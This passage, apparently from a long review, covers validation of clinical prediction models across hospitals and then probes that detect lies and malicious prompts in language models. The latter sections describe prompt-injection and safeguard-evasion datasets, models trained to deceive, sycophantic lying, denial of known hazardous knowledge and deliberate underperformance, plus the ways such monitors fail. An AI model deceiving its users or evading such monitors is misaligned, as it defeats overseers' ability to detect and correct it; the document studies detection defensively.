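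To test the released model itself, the team needs new data. Collins and colleagues recommend testing it in later studies, one for each population where doctors intend to use the model. Alternatively, the team could train the model on hospitals A to D, release it, and use hospital E only for testing. This would test the released model directly, but at only one hospital, and the model would have less training data.

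### Costs and reporting

The amount of computing depends mostly on the tuning. The table assumes five hospitals and 20 possible settings. For LODO and internal–external cross-validation, the team chooses the settings by leaving out each training hospital in turn.

| Protocol | Training runs | Scores on unseen hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer matrix | 100 | 20 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 405 | 5 |
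| Internal–external cross-validation, including the final model | 506 | 5 |
| Fixed division: three hospitals for training, one for validation, one for testing | 20 | 1 |
| Artificial changes to the test set | No extra runs | 0 |

Using held-out scans from the training hospitals to choose the settings would cut the number of LODO runs from 405 to 100. Even 506 runs may take only minutes for a small statistical model, but they could be too expensive for a large neural network.

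Getting the data is often the larger part of the work, because someone has to label the scans, find duplicates and check that the labels mean the same thing across datasets. Privacy rules may also prevent hospitals from combining their records, which makes ordinary LODO impossible. The team can still send a finished model to each hospital and ask for the scores.

A report on such a test can be short, but a reader needs at least the following:

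- For each dataset, where and when the examples came from, who labelled them and how, how many there are, and how common each label is. The report should also mention any overlap between datasets and any dataset that the team considered but left out.
- How the team chose the settings and the threshold, which data it used for this, and how often it looked at results from the test sources.
- The score on every dataset, with a confidence interval, and the worst result. For a classifier, this should include a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUC, and the hit rate and false alarm rate at the threshold that users will have. With several datasets, a prediction interval for a new one belongs here too.
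- Where the team intends people to use the model, which of the tested sources resemble that setting, and whether the released model is one of those tested or a new one trained on all the data.

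## Clinical prediction models tested in other trials and hospitals

In five drug trials for schizophrenia, about a third of the patients were in remission after four weeks. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict which patients would reach remission. They tested their models at four levels, from the training data to whole trials not used in training.

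### Five antipsychotic trials

All five trials compared an antipsychotic drug with a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale, but they enrolled different kinds of patients. One took adults in their first episode of illness, two took adults with chronic schizophrenia, one took older adults and one took teenagers. The trials ran at 194 sites on four continents, and 1,513 patients had results at four weeks.

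The researchers had 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood tests and treatment. They used an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors, often to zero. For cross-validation within a trial, they left out a tenth of its patients at a time. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Test data | Average | Range | Results above chance |
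|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The 0.72 on the training data is the "high accuracy" within a trial that the paper's abstract contrasts with chance performance outside it. On held-out patients from the same trial, the models averaged only 0.60, so two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 had already occurred within the trial. The 0.60 is itself probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same held-out parts to choose the best of 400 settings.

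A balanced accuracy of 0.54 is almost useless to a doctor. If a model correctly identified 54% of the patients who would reach remission and 54% of those who wouldn't, a favourable prediction would raise a patient's chance of remission only from 34% to 38%.

The models may still have learned something. The trial of older adults had only 99 patients, 24 of them in remission, so its margin of error is about 12 points. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.60 would often fail to beat chance in a trial that small. But the pattern was the same with other definitions of recovery and with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

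Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials. The trials may not have collected the right information, or enough of it. Outcomes may also depend on details such as how a trial recruits and treats its patients. A model trained on one trial can't learn their effect, because these details are the same for everyone in that trial.

### Did the models have too many predictors?

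*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor performance on new patients to the number of predictors. Each useless predictor gives a model another chance to fit a coincidence, so adding predictors can make it worse on new patients.

To test this, they took 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five. They pooled the 4,634 patients and drew training and test sets at random, in the same sizes as in the original study, so differences between trials couldn't explain a poor result. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received the drug), elastic nets averaged 0.58 and random forests 0.61. They then added random numbers to match the 217 and 137 predictors the original study had used for the two methods, and the averages fell to 0.54 and 0.53.

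So useless predictors are enough to produce a result like the original one, but they may not have produced it. The original study's extra predictors were real measurements, such as blood tests, and Hieronymus and colleagues didn't test how informative those were. The original elastic-net scores also fell within the expected range both with and without the added noise, so they don't show whether useless predictors caused the original result.

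The original models scored higher on held-out patients from their own trial (0.60) than on other trials (0.54), and useless predictors can't easily explain this difference either. The models tested within a trial had the same 217 predictors but at most 433 patients to learn from, while the models trained on four trials had more than 1,000, so useless predictors should have hurt the within-trial models more. Some of the difference may be due to chance or to choosing the settings on the held-out parts, but real differences between the trials remain a plausible cause.

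The reply is more convincing in showing that a weak signal carries over. A combination of five models with 33 predictors reached 0.60 after training on 384 patients and 0.63 after training on 4,384. The researchers also left out each of the 18 trials in turn, and 16 results fell within the 95% range for random patient groups of the same size. If the trials were interchangeable, two or more results would fall outside that range about 23% of the time, so having two outside it is little evidence that the trials differ. However, the ranges are wide for small trials and could hide moderate differences.

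The combined model scored 0.68 on three further trials, which had no placebo group. This is the cleanest test in the paper, because the researchers had used the other 18 trials to tune some of the settings. It may also have been an easier test, since only 13% of these patients had no four-week result, compared with 31% in the 18 trials, and 1,070 of the 1,508 patients came from a single trial.

Hieronymus and colleagues say their results are far from clinically useful. They also warn that the models may rely on the trivial fact that patients who start a trial close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to end up below it.

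### An external test that succeeded

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had more success with two other trials. They used 594 patients with established schizophrenia from an American trial, and a European trial with 323 patients in their first episode. They trained a model on each trial to predict remission after three months from 91 predictors that both trials had recorded.

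The American model had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in cross-validation, 72.6% at seven American sites left out of training, and 63.5% on the European patients. The European model had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% on European patients and 65.7% on the American patients. Testing each model on the other group was demanding because 31% of the American patients were in remission at three months, compared with 68% of the European patients.

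The result depended on the outcome being predicted. Models that predicted a fall in symptoms of at least 25%, rather than remission, were weak on their own trial and failed on the other one. Remission depends on how severe a patient's symptoms are at the end, which is related to how severe they were at the start, so starting severity helps predict it. Starting severity is much less helpful for predicting a percentage change.

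The predicted probabilities also transferred poorly. The American model overestimated the risk that European patients would not reach remission, as expected from the difference in remission rates. Its probabilities were off by an average of 23 percentage points for European patients and 16 for American patients; Coutts and colleagues consider 10 or less good. They conclude that the models are not ready for clinics and may need recalibrating for each group of patients.

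### What a drop can mean

In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict when intensive care patients would deteriorate. Only 84 of the studies tested a model at another hospital. The AUC at the new hospital was lower by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half the cases, but in 5.5% it was higher by more than 0.05. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, supplied data for 70 of the 84 studies, so the average is weak evidence about hospitals in other countries.

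A different mix of patients can move the AUC in either direction, even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a model gives every patient the right risk of death. At one hospital, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%, and the AUC is 0.74. At another, half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%, and the AUC is 0.62. The predictions are just as good at the second hospital, but its patients are harder to tell apart because their risks are closer together.

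Wrong or mismatched labels can also lower a score. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe an X-ray that a labelling program marked as pneumonia, although the radiologist had reported no sign of it. The meaning of the inputs can also change between hospitals. A hospital that tests only its sickest patients for a substance will record different typical values from one that tests everybody.

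The original signal may also have been weak. A model that mostly learned coincidences will do badly on new patients anywhere, including at its own hospital, as the antipsychotic models did. Finally, the relation between input and outcome may differ between datasets. If one hospital treats a complication better than another, patients with identical records will have different chances of survival at the two hospitals.

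A team can separate some of these causes. Testing the model on new patients from the original hospital shows how much of what it learned was coincidence. Having the same doctors relabel a sample from both hospitals shows whether the labels differ. Comparing the model with one trained on the second hospital's data, as in WILDS, can show whether the outcome is harder to predict there.

### Adjusting for the mix of patients

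Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, developed a way to separate the effect of patient mix from the other causes. They used Dutch records of patients who had an aortic valve replaced through a catheter, from the five hospitals with the most patients. Of the 10,693 patients, 3.3% died within 30 days. The researchers left out each hospital in turn, trained a simple regression model on 80% of the patients from the other four, and kept the remaining 20% for an internal test.

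The method measures how unusual each patient is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on the four hospitals' patients, so it reconstructs the records of similar patients well and those of unusual patients badly. A large reconstruction error therefore indicates an unusual patient. The four hospitals can share the trained network with others without sharing their patients' records.

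The researchers then weight the patients at the left-out hospital so that, as a group, they resemble the patients at the other four. In the earlier X-ray example, portable scans made up a quarter of the total at the first hospital and half at the second. Weighting each portable scan at the second hospital by 0.5 and every other scan there by 1.5 restores the first hospital's mix, and the error falls from 17% to 14%. The remaining three-point gap above the first hospital's 11% comes from labelling, which weighting can't correct.

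In the Dutch study, when Hospital 1, 3, 4 or 5 was left out of training, the model did worse on that hospital than on the internal test. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests the gap there came largely from the mix of patients.

The gap remained at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and weighting raised the figure only to 2.8%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the relation between patients' characteristics and their risk of death may differ at this hospital. The difference could also be due to chance, because 2.7% of 1,672 patients is only about 45 deaths, and a 95% interval for the death rate runs from about 2.0% to 3.6%.

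The study's main performance measure, the Brier score, also complicates the comparison because it depends on how common death is. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores about 0.026 where 2.7% of patients die and 0.037 where 3.9% do, as at Hospital 4. Errors were much larger for unusual patients, perhaps partly because more of them die. The AUC also differed between usual and unusual patients, so the death rate is probably not the whole explanation.

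Whether the weighted score is appropriate depends on who will use the model. If the original four hospitals will use it, they need the score on patients like theirs, and they can withhold predictions for very unusual patients. When the researchers left out Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less typical, then sharply in the least typical tenth. If Hospital 4 wants to use the model, it has to treat those patients too, and giving them less weight would hide errors that matter to it.

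### X-rays and blood pressure

Rafferty and Rajan tested seven network designs on four public collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, and PadChest from Spain. They matched six labels across the collections and used only one standard chest view. The table shows the average AUC over the six labels for DenseNet161, the design with the best internal AUC on three of the four collections.

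| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| CheXpert | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Several of these scores are no better than guessing, whereas the networks in the earlier pneumonia study had an AUC of about 0.7 or more at other hospitals. A different mix of patients seems unlikely to cause such a large drop by itself. The collections also processed their images differently, which is a plausible cause.

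Scores sometimes differed widely between network designs. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored from 0.485 to 0.860 on PadChest. But Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of this range came from the design and how much from chance in training.

The thresholds also worked poorly on new data. With thresholds chosen on PadChest, DenseNet161 flagged 99.4% of the positive cases in CheXpert but correctly classified only 4.5% of the negative ones as negative. New thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but with an AUC of 0.646, the network would then miss many more of the positive cases.

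Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, tried to estimate the average blood pressure of intensive care patients from other measurements, such as heart rate and blood tests. They trained a model on 7,167 patients from the MIMIC-III database and tested it on 1,060 from eICU. They report R², the share of the variation between patients that a model explains. For systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), R² was 0.248 on MIMIC-III and −0.024 on eICU. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the group's average for every patient.

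Six of the model's 22 inputs had no match in eICU, so the researchers had filled them in with typical values from MIMIC-III. To see whether this caused the failure, they trained a second model on 16 inputs that both databases had. Its R² on eICU was even lower, at −0.115, which they take as their strongest evidence of deep differences between hospitals. But its typical error was also smaller, at 17.3 mmHg instead of 18.7. R² and the error can fall together only if the two tests used different patients, which weakens the comparison.

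Attempts to correct the second model helped little. Recalibrating its predictions raised R² from −0.170 to 0.024, but the paper describes fitting this correction on MIMIC-III, so the result doesn't show how much recalibrating on the new hospitals' own patients would help. Training with more weight on the MIMIC-III patients who most resembled the eICU patients gave an R² of −0.141. This is some evidence against patient mix as the main cause of the poor performance, though the weights could only account for differences in the 16 inputs.

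### One external test or repeated local tests

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a good external result. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one favourable test elsewhere does not validate a model, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. They also doubt that one fixed model should work everywhere. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where the patients and care are so different.

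One proposal is for each hospital to first test a prediction model on its own past records. The hospital then runs the model in "silent mode", recording the predictions without acting on them, and compares them with what happens to the patients. It can use these results to adjust the model before doctors rely on it, and it repeats the test regularly afterwards. The proposal cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program. After criticism of the program's local performance, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

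Local testing shows how well a model predicts outcomes for a hospital's own patients, but it needs enough local cases. Hospital 5 in the Dutch study had about 45 deaths in 11 years of records, or roughly four a year. With so few deaths, an annual test could miss a serious decline in the model's performance. An adjusted model also needs testing on local patients whose data weren't used to adjust it, which leaves even fewer cases for each step.

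The results become harder to interpret once doctors act on the predictions. If a warning of high risk leads to treatment that saves the patient, it will look like a false alarm in the records because the patient survived. Silent mode, in which doctors don't see the predictions, avoids this problem until the hospital starts using the model.

External tests also help a hospital choose between products before testing locally. The hospital can't easily run two products in silent mode for a year, but results from twenty other hospitals would show how much each product's performance varies. External tests are therefore worth keeping, despite the strong case for local testing. Small hospitals especially need evidence from elsewhere because they can collect so little of their own.

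### Reporting guidelines and regulation

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, covers what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. They should describe the patients, the predictors, the outcome and any missing data, and explain how the data for building the model differ from the data for testing it. They should give performance with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients, and report variation between hospitals if they examined it. Coutts and colleagues followed the checklist, so readers can see that the American model had a balanced accuracy of 71.0% for men but only 63.3% for women. TRIPOD+AI is only a reporting guideline, so it doesn't set a minimum score, and a study with no external test can comply with it.

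The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device, including testing before release and changes afterwards. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to show that their test data are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It also asks for results by patient group and encourages companies to plan how they will monitor performance once the product is in use.

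Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, deals with updates. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan can include changes that differ between hospitals, so a company could use it for the kind of local adjustment that Youssef and colleagues propose.

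## Detectors of lies and malicious prompts in language models

Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word into a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The most common type, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as a warning. To build a lie detector, researchers record the model's activations on honest and dishonest answers, then use logistic regression to find weights that separate the two.

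Such detectors matter for AI safety because companies now let language models act as agents that read emails and web pages and use tools with little supervision. An outsider can put malicious instructions into something an agent reads, and an agent may also mislead the people it works for. A second language model can monitor the text, but running it takes a lot of compute. A linear probe takes almost none, and Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) add in *The Geometry of Lies* that it may catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

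A deployed detector will face attacks and lies that nobody had collected when it was trained, so its performance on new datasets matters more than its held-out score.

### A study of 18 prompt datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training, instructions hidden in documents, and attempts to extract secrets. The harmless ones include everyday questions and company emails. Fomin recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each prompt and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds apart.

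In ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test parts, the AUC was 0.996. On the held-out test sets that six of the datasets provide, it was 0.997. Fomin then merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, and ran a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, in which the AUC fell to 0.912. In cross-validation, a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one in about 0.4% of pairs. In the LODO test, this happened in 8.8% of pairs.

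The table compares accuracy on the six official test sets with accuracy when the probe had seen nothing from that dataset.

| Dataset | Gap in points | Held-out accuracy | Left-out accuracy | Prompts in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 25.4 | 94.5% | 69.1% | 10,000 |
| mosscap | 20.1 | 99.5% | 79.4% | 27,728 |
| qualifire | 18.0 | 95.8% | 77.8% | 5,000 |
| enron | 16.6 | 99.2% | 82.6% | 4,000 |
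| deepset | 2.5 | 80.2% | 77.7% | 116 |
| safeguard | 1.2 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 2,060 |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset. The deepset test set is so small that its gap could easily be chance, but the four large gaps can't be. A probe trained on part of each of those four datasets got at least 94% of that dataset's new prompts right, so the datasets aren't simply hard. The deepset prompts do seem hard, since the probe did poorly on them even after training on that dataset.

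Fomin found similar gaps in AUC with the activations of other language models: 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four had scored above 0.99 in cross-validation. The difficult datasets varied by model. For example, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of one set of attacks against agents, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none. Fomin chose the layer for each model by its accuracy on left-out data, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

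### Seven remedies that didn't close the gap

An obvious possibility is that the probe uses the source of each prompt as a shortcut. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from sparse autoencoder features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which most entries are zero and each ideally stands for one concept. With the raw activations that the main probe used, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

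Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a detector less dependent on its training datasets. The table shows how each changed the overall result on left-out data.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Setting 22 suspected shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training a network to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
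| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

These changes seem to be in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, but a gain of less than one point is small on either scale. Fomin didn't search all possible settings, so a better-tuned version might help more.

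Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify a dataset apparently also carry some of the information that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. This would explain why the gap is hard to close. For example, if attacks in one dataset are mostly emails, a feature for "email" helps identify both the dataset and the attacks.

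### What could be wrong with the 8.4 points

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious examples and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can label every example in these one-class datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset it comes from, which makes the cross-validation score unusually easy to inflate. The gap also appears on the mixed datasets, where it averaged 12.5 points of accuracy, excluding one dataset that is 95% malicious. The one-class datasets could still have contributed to that gap if the probes learned shortcuts from them that failed on the mixed ones.

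Fomin's AUC of 0.912 also pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Pooling was hard to avoid, because a dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own. On the six mixed datasets, the separate AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a company that set its threshold on old data could get a very different rate of false alarms on new prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that uses LODO specifically to check whether thresholds transfer.

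An audit found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, were exact duplicates across datasets. When LODO leaves one dataset out, copies of its prompts remain in the others, so it doesn't remove this leakage, although Fomin says it does. Accuracy on harmless prompts from left-out datasets is therefore probably a little too high.

The weakest part of the case is the cause. To find shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full probe with its weight w(−i) when dataset i was left out of training:

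retention = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w(−i) / w

A feature counts as a shortcut if it lost more than half its weight when some dataset was missing. By this rule, 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe were shortcuts. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the share ranges from 14% to 56%. But when Fomin removed all 14, the average AUC on the mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features may have taken over their role, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The datasets' labels might also be based on different definitions of "malicious", which no change to the features would fix.

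### The next prompt dataset

The Llama probe's accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16.4 points. The 95% prediction interval for its accuracy on another dataset runs from about 45% to 100%, the maximum possible.

This is only a rough figure, because accuracy means different things on different datasets. If every prompt is malicious, accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe flags, and if every prompt is harmless, it is the share that the probe does not flag.

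| Kind of dataset | Number | Average left-out accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only malicious prompts | 6 | 73.2% | 42.8%–98.9% |
| Both kinds | 6 | 77.2% | 63.1%–96.7% |
| Only harmless prompts | 5 | 93.5% | 82.6%–99.6% |

Missed attacks are the larger problem. For the six datasets with only malicious prompts, the same calculation gives an interval from about 14% to 100% for the detection rate on a seventh such dataset. The interval is rough because there are only six results and the bell curve fits them badly, but these results don't justify promising a customer that the probe will catch most attacks of a new kind.

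Other types of detector have the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a text classifier trained on synthetic prompts. Its accuracy was 97.6% on attacks built from templates that weren't in its training data, about the same as on attacks built from templates that were. This is a stricter test than a random split, but the templates still came from the same project. On a public dataset of prompts written by people, the classifier detected fewer than half of the malicious ones. A classifier trained on that dataset's training split detected 98.3%. In Fomin's collection, a detector from deepset, the source of that public dataset, flagged nearly every attack, but also 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

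### Lie detectors on other kinds of lie

A lie is harder to label than a malicious prompt, because a false statement can be an honest mistake. Al Zami and colleagues use a common definition, in which a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. They take a model's beliefs to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well probes transfer between different kinds of truth. It uses five sets of true and false statements, about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and adds two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and true statements count as lies.

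On Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but were close to chance on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of only about 0.28 on the five truth types. Reversing its answers would give 0.72, so it had learned something related to truth, but with the sign reversed. This happened because its training labels marked true statements as lies.

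A single probe trained on all the domains together scored highly on each of them. This shows that one set of weights can handle all these cases, and that the narrow probes failed because their training data didn't lead to those weights. But the researchers tested the joint probe only on domains included in its training data, so its scores are in-distribution results. They don't show that the probe would recognise an eighth kind of lie, and Ying and colleagues warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

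They also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers, with an R² of 0.98. If u and v are the weights of probes trained on two domains, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the domain used for testing, the measure is

uᵀΣv / sqrt(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. That makes the result less surprising, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. The correlation helps explain past failures, but a team can't use it to predict performance on a new kind of lie, because training the second probe requires labelled examples of that kind.

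### Cross-dataset tests with a common shortcut

A detector can also pass a cross-dataset test by recognising something other than lying. The probe in *Rift* (2026) learned from lies about one subject, such as geography, and detected lies about another, such as science, with an AUC of 1.000. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a game of fiction, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the format. Testing on more subjects wouldn't reveal this unless the format changed as well.

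*Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four models, includes a harder dataset in which the models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that they know it. The benchmark's standard probe, trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the answers well, but it still flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers.

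A high AUC on this dataset can be misleading. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer contains such a denial gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording (78 lies and 112 honest answers). They had built several detectors from the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. At the middle layer of Llama, the three main detectors did no better on these answers than random directions might, because they had been responding mostly to the wording.

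### Perfect aliasing

Sometimes two properties have the same label on every training example, so the training data cannot show which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and demonstrates it with a game in which a language model knows a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

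| Who asks | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect the truth, using conversations with allies and labelling each one with the secret value. A probe meant to detect the prescribed answer would be trained on exactly the same labels, so it would be the same probe. A held-out test with allies can't show which of the two the probe detects, however large the test is.

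With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so for the same probe

AUC for the truth + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. The secret value was still readable, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low AUC does not show that the model had learned to hide what it knew. The first probe detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994.

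The probe trained on both kinds had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Aliasing doesn't always cause failure. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, probes trained only on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

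A related experiment is a clear case of underspecification. Jayabahu created versions of Llama-3.1-8B by giving the model different instructions to deceive rivals, then compared two probes on each version. One probe was trained on a reference version and stayed fixed, while the other was retrained on each version. On one version, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals, the fixed probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the retrained probe had an AUC of 0.080.

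### A stress test of eight earlier probes

The game is artificial, but real training data for lie detectors contain similar coincidences. When a model lies, it is usually also giving an unlikely answer or disobeying an instruction to be honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight earlier probes had learned to detect features like these instead of truth.

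The main test used 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted the characters' false answers as lies because the model answered correctly when it wasn't playing a role. In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt.

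Three further tests each reversed one coincidence. The true answer was the less likely one in one test, contradicted the beliefs of the character the model was playing in another, and broke an instruction in the third. In the instruction test, for example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate a correct answer in round brackets as more truthful than a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because the researchers also adapted one of them to a chat format.

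| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
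| Stories with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of true and false chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

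Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column. When the prompt no longer reveals the answer, the score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" falls from 0.901 to 0.328. In the instruction test, all but one of the earlier probes do worse than guessing, which suggests that they score obedient answers as more truthful. The exception scores 0.956 on that test but ranks the answers exactly backwards in the test of the character's belief.

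The researchers trained the new probe themselves on simple facts, including examples where the prompt demands a false answer, so that the true answer breaks the instruction. Its perfect scores on likelihood and instructions are weak evidence, because the researchers designed its training data around those two problems. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained no role-playing characters. Still, the researchers designed the probe after seeing how the others failed, so it needs testing on data that nobody had looked at. They also expect to find more such coincidences. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three extra tests but 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt, which the three known coincidences don't explain.

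A possible alternative to changing the training examples is to restrict a probe to a few of the main directions in which the training activations vary, as Yoo and Skapars (2026) did in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. With the right directions, their probe did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Choosing the directions without labels from the new data is difficult. When a language model chose them by reading examples, this closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading but only 25% on one about models that deliberately underperform.

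### Broad training data or separate probes

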